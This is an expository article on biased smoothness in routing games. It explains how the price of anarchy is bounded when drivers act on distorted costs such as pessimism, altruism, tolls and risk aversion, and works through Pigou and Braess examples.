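# Biased smoothness: bounding true welfare when players optimize distorted costs

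## The true game, the perceived game and the ratio to be bounded

Biased smoothness is a condition on the costs of a game. If a game meets it, the total cost when players choose selfishly stays within a known factor of the lowest possible total, even when the players respond to costs that differ from the real ones. The idea comes from algorithmic game theory, the part of computer science that studies systems in which self-interested users make separate choices. Most of its worked cases concern traffic. Drivers leave a margin for delays, pay tolls, misjudge how busy a road will be, or consider the people behind them. Each of these habits moves some drivers onto other roads, which changes the total time lost. The theory is used to work out how bad that total can get across all networks.

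### Routing games and the price of anarchy

An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how selfish choices waste time. Two roads lead from s to t, and one unit of traffic, representing a very large number of drivers, has to make the trip. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic is on it. This variable road is never slower than the fixed one, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the fixed road instead, they would still need an hour, but the rest would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 3/4 of an hour, which is the lowest any split can achieve. The average travel time under selfish driving is therefore 4/3 of the best possible average.

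The general model is the nonatomic routing game, in which each player is too small to affect anyone alone. In Roughgarden's *Routing Games* (2007), every road, or resource, has a cost c(x) that depends only on its load x and never falls as the load grows. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads. Traffic is in equilibrium when no route in use has a higher cost than another route between the same two points. The social cost C is the total cost to all drivers, which is load times cost, c(x)x, summed over the roads. Every such game has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria have the same social cost.

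Equilibrium and optimum differ because a driver ignores the delay he causes to others. One more driver on a road with load x incurs a cost of c(x) and slows each of the x drivers already there by c′(x), the slope of the cost function. Roughgarden shows that when the total cost xc(x) is convex, the optimum of the original game is the equilibrium of a second game on the same roads, in which each driver faces the full marginal cost c(x) + xc′(x). In Pigou's example the marginal costs are 1 and 2x, which are equal at x = 1/2.

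The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this worst-case comparison in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

Pigou's ratio of 4/3 also appears in Braess's paradox. The network has four junctions s, a, b and t. The roads from s to a and from b to t have cost x, where x is the fraction of traffic using the road, and the roads from s to b and from a to t have cost 1. Traffic divides evenly between the two routes, and each driver's cost is 3/2. If a zero-cost link from a to b is added, the route s–a–b–t is never worse than the old ones, so all the traffic moves to it. Both variable-cost roads then carry all the traffic, and each driver's cost rises to 2. The optimum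 is still 3/2, since the drivers could ignore the link, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

An atomic congestion game has finitely many players. The cost of a resource still depends on how many players use it, but a player who switches to a resource raises its load and has to take the higher cost into account. This makes the games harder to analyse, and their equilibria can be worse. Roughgarden gives an example with four players on a triangle of one-way roads, where some roads are free and the others cost x, the number of players using them. Each player can go directly or through the third corner. If all go directly, each has cost 1 and the total is 4. If all take the detour, two players have cost 3 and two have cost 2, for a total of 10. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, a player who switched alone to the direct road would have the same cost as before. The price of anarchy is defined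 by the worst equilibrium, so here it is 10/4 = 5/2.

### The smoothness inequality

Solving for the equilibrium of each network separately would never give a bound for all of them. Smoothness gets around this by looking at one resource at a time. A cost function c is smooth, with constants (λ, μ), where λ ≥ 0 and μ < 1, if for all loads x and x′

c(x)x′ ≤ λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x.

Here x can be read as the load in equilibrium and x′ as the load in some better arrangement. The left side applies equilibrium costs to the better arrangement. Under the inequality, this quantity cannot be large unless the better arrangement or the equilibrium has a high cost.

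If every resource satisfies the inequality with the same constants, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ). The proof has two steps.

1. Freeze the cost of every resource at its equilibrium value c(x). At these frozen prices every driver is already on a cheapest route, so no rearrangement of the traffic can lower the total bill. Summed over resources, Σ c(x)x ≤ Σ c(x)x′ for every feasible arrangement x′. This is the variational inequality, and it is the only place where the proof uses the fact that x is an equilibrium.
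2. Apply smoothness to each term on the right. This gives C(x) ≤ λC(x′) + μC(x). Move μC(x) to the left and divide by 1−μ, and C(x) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(x′). Now let x′ be the optimum.

The remaining step is to find constants for a class of cost functions, which doesn't depend on the network. For affine costs, c(x) = ax + b with a and b at least zero, the difference c(x)x′ − c(x′)x′ equals ax′(x − x′). If x′ exceeds x, this is at most zero. Otherwise, x′ and x − x′ are nonnegative numbers that add up to x, so their product is at most x²/4. The difference is therefore at most ax²/4, which is no more than a quarter of c(x)x. Affine costs thus have the constants (1, 1/4), and the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3, which Pigou's two roads attain. Correa and colleagues obtain the same quarter geometrically. A rectangle above the rising cost line and below the level of the equilibrium cost fills at most half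 of the triangle between the two, and that triangle fills at most half of the rectangle that represents c(x)x.

Steeper costs give weaker bounds. According to Correa and colleagues, the worst ratio over all possible networks is 1.626 for quadratic costs, 1.896 for cubic costs and 2.151 for polynomials of degree four, and it grows without limit as the degree rises. A smoothness bound guarantees a limit on the ratio, but it can be a poor forecast of the actual ratio. Transport planners usually model congestion with polynomials of degree four, yet the largest ratio was 1.15 in a computational study of realistic road networks that the same paper cites.

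*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roguhgarden, 2015) introduced the name "smoothness" and a version of the inequality for finite games. In that paper, affine congestion games have the constants (5/3, 1/3), which give a bound of 5/2, the ratio in the triangle example. The bound also holds for no-regret play, in which players keep adjusting and may never reach an equilibrium. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) proves that the affine bounds of 4/3 and 5/2 are tight.

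### Players who act on other costs

All of this assumes that the players minimize the same costs that the analyst adds up. Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, drop this assumption and work with two games on one network: the true game, whose costs c measure welfare, and the perceived game, whose costs ĉ the players act on. Any difference between c and ĉ counts as a distortion, whether it comes from an error, a preference or a toll.

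Traffic settles at an equilibrium of the perceived game, but its social cost depends on the true costs. The biased price of anarchy is the true social cost of the perceived game's worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest true social cost. If ĉ = c, this is the ordinary price of anarchy. When all players share one distortion, the perceived game is another routing game, with one equilibrium cost. The definition specifies the worst equilibrium because, when players' distortions differ, an equilibrium still exists but there may be several with different costs.

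One simple distortion is pessimism. A driver with pessimism factor p plans as if every load x were px, so his perceived cost is ĉ(x) = c(px). Meir and Parkes work out its effect in a quadratic version of the Braess network. The roads from s to a and from b to t cost x², the roads from s to b and from a to t cost 1, and the link from a to b is free.

Drivers without distortion all take s–a–b–t, and each has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. At the optimum, only about 15.5 per cent of them use the link and the rest are divided between the two outer routes, for a social cost of about 1.23. The price of anarchy is about 1.63, the highest possible with quadratic costs.

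If every driver has a pessimism factor of 3, drivers perceive the cost of a variable road as (3x)² = 9x² instead of x², while the perceived cost of the fixed roads doesn't change. With the traffic split evenly over the outer routes, each variable road carries half of it and seems to cost 9/4. The perceived cost is then 3.25 for an outer route and 4.5 for the route over the link, so nobody uses the link. The true cost of an outer route is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, and the biased price of anarchy is 1.25/1.23, or about 1.02.

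| Traffic pattern | Share using the link | Load on each variable road | True social cost | Ratio to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without distortion | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1.63 |
| Optimum | 15.5% | 0.577 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Equilibrium with p = 3 | 0% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

Drivers who greatly overestimate congestion end up far better off in this network than drivers who perceive it correctly. The marginal cost of a road that costs x² is 3x², so a pessimist who perceives p²x² unintentionally takes into account some of the delay he causes others. At p = √3, about 1.73, the perceived cost equals the marginal cost and traffic settles at the optimum. At p = 3 he overshoots, but this does little harm here because the link is already empty at p = 2 and more pessimism changes nothing.

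In other games, pessimism can do unlimited damage. Another of Meir and Parkes' examples has two parallel roads, with costs 1 and 2x/p. Drivers with pessimism factor p see the second road's cost as 2x, so they split evenly between the roads whatever p is, and their true social cost never falls below 1/2. Once p reaches 4, the optimum puts everyone on the second road at a cost of 2/p, which is also what undistorted drivers would do. The ratio of the pessimistic drivers' true cost to the optimum is then (p + 1)/4, which is 2.75 for p = 10 and grows without bound as p increases.

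Both the true and the perceived costs in that example are affine, so each game on its own has a price of anarchy of at most 4/3. A low price of anarchy in each game therefore guarantees nothing about the pair, and any useful condition has to involve c and ĉ together, as the biased-smoothness condition does. The price of anarchy also depends heavily on how players' preferences are modelled. According to *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (2015), earlier work on risk-averse players found that it falls under some models and becomes unbounded under others.

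### Whose costs count as welfare

One objection to separating true costs from perceived costs is that players who minimize ĉ may simply care about ĉ. A commuter who takes a slower road because its travel time is predictable has made no mistake, and it seems odd to count the extra minutes he willingly spends as a welfare loss. On this view, the perceived game is the real one, and we should report its ordinary price of anarchy.

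One of Meir and Parkes's two replies is that the true cost may be the objective of whoever designs or studies the system, and an analyst with other goals can define a different true game. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, make this case for traffic. Their drivers minimize expected delay plus a multiple of its variance. A planner works on a longer time-scale than a driver who has to arrive on time, and would typically want to minimize average delay and average emissions, so they judge the outcome by expected delay alone. (They compare it with the equilibrium of risk-neutral drivers rather than the optimum, which makes their measure a deviation ratio.) This is a sound reason to compute the ratio, but a high ratio then shows that the outcome is bad by the planner's objective, and the drivers may or may not be worse off by their own.

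The other reply is that players can be wrong. They may not know that a road exists, may misjudge how its delay grows with traffic or how many others are travelling, or may assign the wrong probability to a rare event. A driver who makes such an error acts on ĉ but experiences c, so the true cost is his own cost by any standard and the objection does not apply. But this reply does not cover the commuter who knows the odds and prefers the predictable road, or the driver who makes way for others because he cares about them.

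Tolls fall in between, and whether they count as a cost depends on where the money goes. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, count taxes paid as part of what users suffer. In the Braess network with linear costs, a marginal-cost tax of 1/2 on each of the two variable roads cuts everyone's travel time from 2 to 3/2. Everyone also pays 1/2 in tax, so the cost with tax included is still 2, and the gain has vanished. The same holds in every network with linear costs: marginal-cost taxes never reduce the total of time and tax. If the authority can return the money to the drivers, say as an equal refund to all, travel time alone is the right measure. If it cannot, or if the "tax" is itself a delay that nobody can refund, then the payment belongs in the true cost. (In this network a tax of 1/2 on the link alone does better. It keeps everyone off the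 link, travel time is 3/2, and nobody pays.)

For altruism there is a case in which the dispute does not matter. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study finite games in which player i puts weight β on the social cost and 1−β on his own:

Ĉ_i = (1−β)C_i + βC.

They measure the price of anarchy by the original C because they want to know how the system performs, and differences in how individuals perceive costs do not change that. They also observe that if all n players have the same β and C is the sum of the individual costs, the perceived costs add up to (1−β)C + nβC = (1 − β + βn)C. This is the true total times a constant, which cancels when one outcome's cost is divided by another's, so both measures give the same ratio.

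Both conditions are needed. If the players' weights differ, the perceived total counts the direct costs of the less altruistic players more heavily, so it is no longer a multiple of C.

The result also depends on how altruism is modeled. In nonatomic games the usual perceived cost is ĉ(x) = c(x) + βxc′(x), which adds to a driver's own delay β times the delay he causes others, not β times their whole travel time. On Pigou's roads with perfectly altruistic drivers (β = 1), traffic splits evenly, which is the true optimum, so the biased price of anarchy is 1. The perceived cost is then 1 on each road, for a total of 1. Putting only a quarter of the traffic on the variable road would lower the perceived total by 1/8, to 7/8, so the true optimum is inefficient when judged by perceived costs.

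Observing the drivers could not settle which total is right. A player's choices depend only on differences in perceived cost between his options, so adding an amount he cannot affect to his perceived cost does not change his behavior. It does change the perceived total and any ratio computed from it. An analyst who wants to judge players by what they care about therefore needs to know more about them than how they drive.

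## Testing the condition when all players share one distortion

A resource's true cost c is biased-smooth with respect to its perceived cost ĉ, with constants (λ, μ), if for all loads x and x′

c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x,

where λ ≥ 0 and μ < 1. The loads x and x′ mean the same as in the ordinary inequality, except that x is now the load in an equilibrium of the perceived game. The left side starts from the road's true cost in equilibrium and adds the change in load, priced at what the players perceive. The right side contains only true costs. Without a distortion, ĉ = c, the left side shrinks to c(x)x′ and the ordinary smoothness inequality returns.

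The sign of x′ − x determines which distortions do harm. Overestimating the cost of a road that should carry more traffic does harm because x′ − x is positive there, so a higher perceived cost raises the left side. On a road that should carry less traffic, x′ − x is negative, and underestimating the cost does harm. The opposite distortions can help, which is why the pessimists in the quadratic Braess network came so close to the optimum.

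### The proof, line by line

If every road meets the condition with the same constants, the biased price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ). Let x be an equilibrium of the perceived game and x′ any feasible arrangement of the same traffic. All sums are over the roads.

1. Σ ĉ(x)x ≤ Σ ĉ(x)x′. This is the variational inequality of the perceived game, with perceived costs frozen at their equilibrium values in place of true ones.
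2. C(x) ≤ C(x) + Σ ĉ(x)(x′ − x). By line 1, the added sum is at least zero.
3. C(x) + Σ ĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ λC(x′) + μC(x). Since C(x) is the sum of c(x)x, the left side here is the left side of the condition, added up over the roads. Apply the condition to each road.
4. C(x) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(x′). Rearrange as in the ordinary proof, and let x′ be the true optimum.

As Meir and Parkes note, only line 2 differs from the ordinary proof. When players respond to true costs, the variational inequality bounds C(x) directly, because the bill at frozen prices is the social cost. With a distortion, the frozen prices add up to a perceived bill instead, so line 2 uses them only to show that a certain sum is nonnegative, and then adds that sum to the true cost.

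Line 1 of the proof requires a uniform population. Drivers may have different origins and destinations, but they must all perceive the same cost on the same road. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size use roads A and B, one group on each, and each strongly dislikes the other's road. If the groups switch roads, the load on each road stays the same, so x′ = x and the perceived terms vanish from the road-by-road condition. But both groups would feel much worse off, and the sum of their separate variational inequalities would include that loss. The condition does not bound this loss, so mixed populations need another argument.

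The distortion may still differ from road to road. A toll may apply only to bridges, or drivers may misjudge only one motorway. The proof only requires one pair of constants that works for every road. Raising λ or μ never breaks the inequality, so the largest λ and the largest μ found on any road form a valid pair, though the resulting bound may be loose. If one road has the constants (1, 1/4) and another has (4/3, 0), each pair alone gives a bound of 4/3, while the combined pair (4/3, 1/4) gives 16/9. A different pair that works for both roads may give a tighter bound.

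The proof also uses the condition only at the equilibrium load x, so an analyst who knows the equilibrium can test just that load on each road, against all x′. A bound for all networks needs the condition at every load, since any load could be the equilibrium load.

### From capped tolls to general distortions

The inequality came from work on a practical problem with tolls. Full marginal-cost tolls lead selfish traffic to the optimum, but they may require a charge on every road, and the charges can be arbitrarily large. In *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games*, Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer (2010) capped the toll on each road and worked out how much of the benefit remained. Drivers in their model face more than the travel time but less than the full marginal cost, so neither the ordinary price of anarchy nor the theorem on optimal tolls applies. The researchers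 adapted the smoothness argument to this intermediate case.

Schäfer (2012), in *Strategic Behavior in Network Routing*, sets out the scheme and its guarantee. The authority charges the marginal-cost toll where the ceiling allows it and the ceiling itself elsewhere. Suppose that no toll may exceed a share ε of the road's travel time and that costs are polynomials of degree at most d. Once ε reaches d, the outcome is optimal. Below that, the ratio of true cost to the optimum is at most

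1 / [(1+ε)(1 − (d/(d+1)) · ((1+ε)/(d+1))^(1/d))].

For affine costs, a ceiling of half the travel time lowers the worst ratio from 1.33 to 1.07. For polynomials of degree four, a ceiling equal to the travel time lowers it from 2.15 to 1.37. Ceilings matter most on steep roads, because an extra driver there delays others the most.

Chen and colleagues met the same problem in 2011 with altruistic players in finite games. Roughgarden's definition did not carry over because the players' perceived costs include a concern for others that the social cost leaves out. They therefore revised the left side of the inequality. For each player i, who puts weight β_i on others, it now includes his own cost after switching to his part of the better outcome, plus β_i times the change his switch causes in everyone else's cost. Summed over all players, these terms equal the true social cost plus the total perceived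 change from all the single-player switches. The condition for roads has a similar left side, which is a road's true cost plus a perceived change.

Meir and Parkes stated the version for an arbitrary pair c and ĉ in a paper they first posted in 2014 and published in 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. They credit the theorem for uniform populations to Bonifaci and colleagues and present their own statement of it as a general form of what others had shown for particular distortions.

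In *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, Kleer and Schäfer (2016) kept the toll problem's limits on each road but allowed negative as well as positive deviations, and looked for the worst distortion within the limits instead of the best. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, even with linear costs and a single origin and destination, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large networks. A bound that only requires checking each type of road is therefore valuable, even if it is sometimes loose.

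### Two well-behaved games, one bad pair

The earlier example of two parallel roads, with true costs 1 and 2x/p, shows that we can't test the true game and the perceived game separately. At p = 10, the second road costs 0.2x, but the pessimists see it as 2x, and the biased price of anarchy is 2.75.

Each game on its own has a price of anarchy below the affine limit of 4/3. It is 1 in the true game. In the perceived game it is 8/7, because the even split has a total of 1 and the lowest possible total, with a quarter of the traffic on the second road, is 7/8.

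Both ordinary guarantees hold, but they bound different totals. The guarantee for the perceived game bounds the perceived cost of the even split. Turning that into a bound on true cost requires knowing how far apart ĉ and c can be. Here they differ by a factor of p on one road and agree on the other.

The biased condition detects the problem. On the second road, the equilibrium load is 1/2 and the optimal load is 1, so the left side is 0.1 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.5 = 0.55 and the right side is 0.2λ + 0.05μ. With the usual affine constants (1, 1/4), the right side is only about 0.21, so the condition fails. Nearly all of the left side comes from the traffic that should move onto this road, because drivers perceive the road's cost at the equilibrium load as 1 when it is actually 0.1.

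### How far perceived cost may stray from true cost

The condition becomes easier to picture after moving μc(x)x to the left:

(1−μ)c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ λc(x′)x′.

As a function of the load x′, the left side of the condition is a straight line whose slope is the perceived cost ĉ(x). At x′ = x, its height is 1−μ times the road's total cost at that load. The condition requires that this line never rise above the road's total cost curve, c(x′)x′, stretched vertically by λ. A line that is too flat crosses the stretched curve to the left of x, and one that is too steep crosses it to the right. The perceived cost must therefore lie between two limits, which Meir and Parkes derive by choosing suitable values of x′.

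For the lower limit, set x′ = 0. The right side vanishes, and dividing by x leaves

ĉ(x) ≥ (1−μ)c(x).

The upper limit takes more work. Suppose that c is also smooth in the ordinary sense, with constants (λ₀, μ₀), where μ₀ lies between 0 and 1. Set x′ = qx for some q greater than 1. Dropping the term (1−μ)c(x)x, which is not negative, gives

ĉ(x)(q − 1) ≤ λq · c(qx).

The cost at the higher load qx is still in the way. Ordinary smoothness, applied to the loads qx and x, gives c(qx)x ≤ λ₀c(x)x + μ₀c(qx)qx, so c(qx) is at most λ₀/(1 − qμ₀) times c(x). With q = 1/√μ₀, the factors combine into

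ĉ(x) ≤ λλ₀/(1−√μ₀)² · c(x).

For affine costs, with λ₀ = 1 and μ₀ = 1/4, the upper limit is 4λ times the true cost.

Both limits are necessary, so no pair of constants works if the ratio ĉ/c approaches zero or infinity at any load. Meir and Parkes also prove a converse, that some pair of constants works if c is smooth and the ratio stays between two positive, finite limits. The ratio therefore determines whether a bound exists, although the bound may be large. In the example with two roads, every value of p meets the condition, but the constants must grow with p.

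On a road with a fixed cost, the total-cost curve is itself a straight line, and the condition reduces exactly to

1−μ ≤ ĉ/c ≤ λ.

The bound λ/(1−μ) then compares the most overestimated road with the most underestimated one. Suppose drivers overestimate the time on a 30-minute road by 20 per cent and underestimate the time on a 40-minute road by 10 per cent, so that both seem to take 36 minutes. If everyone takes the slower road, the ratio of actual to optimal travel time is 40/30, which equals 1.2/0.9. Even without congestion, the loss is as large as in Pigou's example.

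For a road with cost ax and the constants (1, 1/4), the condition holds whenever the perceived cost is between one and three times the true cost. (With ĉ = vc, the inequality holds for all loads when v² − 4v + 3 ≤ 0.) For a fixed cost, the same constants allow only 3/4 to 1 times the true cost. If two pairs of true and perceived costs satisfy the condition with the same constants, so does their sum. The guarantee of 4/3 therefore still holds if drivers perceive the ax part of an affine cost as three times its true size and the fixed part correctly. If they overestimate the fixed part threefold on some roads, λ has to be at least 3.

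### Multiplying every perceived cost by the same factor

A driver who counts every minute as two minutes chooses the same routes as before. A sound test should give the same bound for him, and this one does. Multiply all perceived costs by some w > 0 and split the left side in two:

c(x)x + wĉ(x)(x′ − x) = (1−w)c(x)x + w[c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x)].

If c and ĉ meet the condition with (λ, μ), the bracket is at most λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x. Collecting terms gives the new constants

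(wλ, 1 − w(1−μ)).

The new bound is wλ divided by w(1−μ), and the factor w cancels.

This works for large w only if μ may be negative. For undistorted affine costs with constants (1, 1/4), setting w = 2 gives new constants (2, −1/2), and the bound is still 2/(3/2) = 4/3. Fixed-cost roads now look twice as expensive as they are, so λ must be at least 2. If μ also had to be nonnegative, the best bound would therefore be 2. The increase from 4/3 would come entirely from that restriction, since no driver has changed route. Meir and Parkes's definition avoids this problem by requiring only μ < 1.

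The factor must be the same on every road. If drivers perceive the cost of some roads as double and see the others correctly, they change routes, and the bound has to account for that.

### Full marginal-cost tolls

Tolls provide a check with a known answer. According to Kleer and Schäfer, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that a toll of xc′(x) on every road produces the optimum. With this toll the perceived cost is

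ĉ(x) = c(x) + xc′(x),

which is the slope of the road's total cost. Meir and Parkes observe that the constants are then (1, 0). The condition becomes

c(x)x + [c(x) + xc′(x)](x′ − x) ≤ c(x′)x′.

The left side is the tangent to the total-cost curve at x, and a convex curve never falls below its tangents. For affine costs, the gap between the two sides is a(x′ − x)². The bound is 1/(1−0) = 1, so the equilibrium is optimal in every network if welfare counts travel time but not tolls.

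Convexity of the total cost is essential for the constants (1, 0) to work. Suppose a road's cost equals its load up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher loads. The slope of its total cost drops from 2 to 1 at load 1, so a tangent drawn just below that load soon rises above the curve.

The picture also shows that the marginal cost is the only perceived cost that satisfies the condition with constants (1, 0) at every load. When λ = 1 and μ = 0, the line must touch the curve at x without crossing it, so it must be the tangent. By the rescaling rule, a bound of exactly 1 requires the perceived cost to be the marginal cost or a common multiple of it.

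Other tolls can still be optimal in a particular network. On Pigou's roads, a flat toll of 1/2 on the variable road produces the optimal even split of traffic. At the equilibrium load of 1/2, the perceived cost and the marginal cost are both 1, so the condition holds there with (1, 0). It fails at other loads. The road costs x but drivers perceive x + 1/2, so the ratio ĉ/c grows without limit as the load approaches zero, and no pair of constants satisfies the condition at every load.

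This failure points to a real danger, because a toll that was perfect for the original roads and traffic can lead to ten times the optimal true cost when they change. Suppose the flat toll stays the same, but the fixed road now costs 1/2 and traffic falls to 1/20 of a unit. The variable road then looks more expensive than the fixed one as soon as anybody uses it, so everyone takes the fixed road at a cost of 1/2 each. The optimum puts everyone on the variable road, at a true cost of only 1/20 each.

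### The procedure

The pair of roads with true costs 1 and 0.2x, the second perceived as 2x, can serve as the running example.

1. **Write down c and ĉ for every type of road.** Subtract any charge that all routes bear equally, such as an entry fee for the whole network. Such a fee changes no choice, but it can make ĉ/c infinite on a road that costs nothing when empty, and the test then fails for no good reason. If two drivers see different costs on the same road, the population is mixed and the proof stops at line 1.

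2. **Check that perceived costs belong to roads and that an equilibrium exists.** Kleer and Schäfer note that an equilibrium is certain if ĉ is continuous, never negative and never falls as the load grows. Trouble arises when the distortion belongs to a whole route. Drivers who dislike the standard deviation of their travel time are an example, because standard deviations do not add up road by road. Kleer and Schäfer derive a separate and weaker bound for that case.

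3. **Find the range of ĉ/c over all loads that can occur.** If it reaches down to zero or up to infinity, no constants exist for the whole range. A test at the known equilibrium load may still succeed, but its result applies to that network alone. In the example the ratio is 1 on the first road and 10 on the second, so the test can go on.

4. **Fix λ and compute the smallest μ that works on every road.** On each road this is the largest value, over all x and x′, of

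   [c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x) − λc(x′)x′] / c(x)x.

For a given λ, μ is the largest result among the roads. If μ is 1 or more, this λ is too small. Setting x′ = x in the condition shows that λ + μ must be at least 1, so a smaller sum means there is a mistake in the algebra. In the example, the fixed road requires λ ≥ 1 and μ ≥ 0, and the second road requires μ ≥ 25/λ − 9.

5. **Vary λ to make λ/(1−μ) as small as possible, and allow negative μ.** For ordinary smoothness λ = 1 is always good enough, but with a distortion it often is not. Kleer and Schäfer improved an earlier bound for one-sided errors by setting λ = 1 + δ and recomputing μ, where previous work had kept the μ of the undistorted costs. A useful check is to double every perceived cost and repeat the calculation. If the bound changes, some restriction on the constants is getting in the way. In the example the best choice is λ = 25/9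 and μ = 0, for a bound of about 2.78.

6. **Look for a network that attains the bound.** Two parallel roads are often enough. A gap means that the bound may be loose, or that the example is not yet the worst one. The running example has a ratio of 2.75, slightly below the bound. Changing the second road's true cost to 0.18x, still perceived as ten times that, puts 5/9 of the traffic on it. The true cost is then 0.5 and the optimum 0.18, a ratio of exactly 25/9.

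## Computing the constants for pessimism, altruism, risk aversion and bounded error

With affine costs, the procedure reduces to a quadratic inequality, and one derivation covers both pessimism and altruism. On a road with cost c(x) = ax + b, a pessimist with factor p perceives c(px) = pax + b. An altruist with weight β adds βxc′(x) and perceives (1+β)ax + b. Both scale up the part of the cost that depends on traffic and leave the fixed part unchanged, so Meir and Parkes treat pessimism on affine roads as altruism with β = p − 1.

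### Pessimism

Put the perceived cost pax + b into the biased-smoothness condition and separate the fixed part from the variable part:

bx′ ≤ λbx′ + μbx

paxx′ − (p−1)ax² ≤ λax′² + μax².

The first line holds for all loads exactly when λ ≥ 1 and μ ≥ 0. Dividing the second by ax² and writing t for x′/x turns it into λt² − pt + μ + p − 1 ≥ 0. This holds for every t if

μ ≥ p²/(4λ) − (p − 1).

If a network had no fixed costs, the best choice would be λ = p/2 and μ = 1 − p/2, which gives a bound of exactly 1. This is correct because when every road costs ax, the marginal cost is twice the cost everywhere, so selfish traffic is already optimal, and pessimism only multiplies all costs by p.

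Fixed costs rule out λ = p/2 and μ = 1 − p/2 except at p = 2. When p < 2, p/2 is less than 1, so λ has to increase to 1, which gives μ = (2−p)²/4 and a bound of 4/(4p − p²). When p > 2, 1 − p/2 is negative, so μ has to increase to 0, which gives λ = p²/(4p − 4), and the bound equals λ. At p = 2, the perceived cost 2ax + b equals the marginal cost and the bound is 1.

Examples with two parallel roads show that both formulas are tight. For p up to 2, let the roads cost 1 and x/p. Pessimists see the second road's cost as x, so they all take it, at a true total cost of 1/p. At the optimum, a fraction p/2 of them take it and the total cost is 1 − p/4, so the ratio is 4/(4p − p²). For p = 3, let the second road cost 4x/9 instead. Pessimists see this as 4x/3, so three quarters of them take the second road and the true total cost is 1/2. At the optimum, everyone takes it and the total cost is 4/9,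 so the ratio is 9/8.

The worst network changes with p, so any single network usually does better than the bound. On Pigou's own roads, with costs 1 and x, a share 1/p of the pessimists takes the variable road:

| Pessimism factor p | Worst ratio with affine costs | Ratio on Pigou's roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 1.067 | 1.037 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.083 |
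| 10 | 2.778 | 1.213 |

Any pessimism factor p between 1 and 4 gives a better guarantee than correct perception. On Pigou's roads the ratio cannot exceed 4/3, because even the most pessimistic drivers spend only an hour on the fixed road. But the worst ratio over all networks grows roughly as (p+1)/4.

Optimists, who plan for less traffic than there is, do much worse. The derivation for small p also works for p between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2 it gives a ratio of 16/7, or about 2.29, whereas drivers who double the load reach the optimum. Two roads with costs 1 and 2x attain the 16/7 ratio, because optimists see the second road's cost as x, so they all take it and spend two hours.

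### Altruism and tolls that drivers only partly feel

For altruists, replacing p with 1 + β gives a bound of 4/((3−β)(1+β)) for β from 0 to 1, and (1+β)²/(4β) for β above 1. The same formulas apply when drivers weigh a marginal-cost toll by a factor β, which can happen because the authority setting the toll has to convert minutes into money. If drivers value their time at twice the rate the authority assumed, the toll deters them half as much as intended, so β = 1/2 and the bound is 1.067. If they value it at half that rate, β = 2 and the bound is 1.125. For β up to 3, the worst case is no worse than it is without tolls.

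Altruism is easier to extend to steeper costs than pessimism is. If c(x) = x^d, then xc′(x) = dx^d and the perceived cost is (1+dβ)x^d. With λ = 1 and t = x′/x, the condition becomes

(1+dβ)t − dβ − t^(d+1) ≤ μ.

The left side is largest when t^d = (1+dβ)/(d+1). Substituting that value gives the smallest possible μ, and the bound for β from 0 to 1 is

1 / [1 + dβ − d((1+dβ)/(1+d))^((d+1)/d)].

A polynomial cost is a sum of such terms, and the term of highest degree needs the largest μ, so the bound covers all polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. For β above 1, μ is again 0 and the bound is

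(1+dβ)^(d+1) / (β^d (d+1)^(d+1)).

Meir and Parkes prove that both bounds are tight. Chen and colleagues found the first bound independently. Two roads with costs 1 and x^d/(1+dβ) attain it, since altruists perceive the second road's cost as x^d and all take that road.

The first formula is the earlier guarantee for capped tolls with ε = dβ, because on a road with cost x^d the toll βxc′(x) is dβ times the travel time. On a fourth-degree road, a driver who feels a quarter of the marginal-cost toll (β = 1/4) therefore responds as if the toll equalled his travel time, and the worst ratio for polynomials of degree four is again 1.37. The ratio falls to 1.13 at β = 1/2 and to 1 at β = 1, then rises to 1.18 at β = 2.

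Pessimism and altruism distort costs differently once costs are steeper than affine. Pessimism multiplies x^d by p^d, so its effect grows exponentially with the degree, and Meir and Parkes give the worst ratio as p raised to a power proportional to d. Suppose every road has either a fixed cost or a cost proportional to x⁴. Players who assume double the actual load perceive 16 times the true cost on the variable roads, while the marginal cost there is only 5 times the true cost. This pessimism corresponds to β = 15/4, and the worst ratio is about 1.70. A pessimism factor of 2, which guarantees the optimum on affine roads, is therefore much too large on steep ones. If a network mixes degrees, no single β matches the effect of pessimism on every road.

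### Aversion to variance

In the mean-variance model of Nikolova and Stier-Moses, c(x) is a road's expected delay and v(x) the variance of that delay. Drivers perceive

ĉ(x) = c(x) + γv(x),

where γ measures their aversion to risk. The model assumes that v(x) is at most τc(x) on every road. Only the product γτ affects the bound. If a road takes 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100 and its ratio of variance to mean is 3.33 minutes. A driver with γ = 0.06 per minute adds six minutes to the 30. If no road is riskier relative to its mean, γτ = 0.2.

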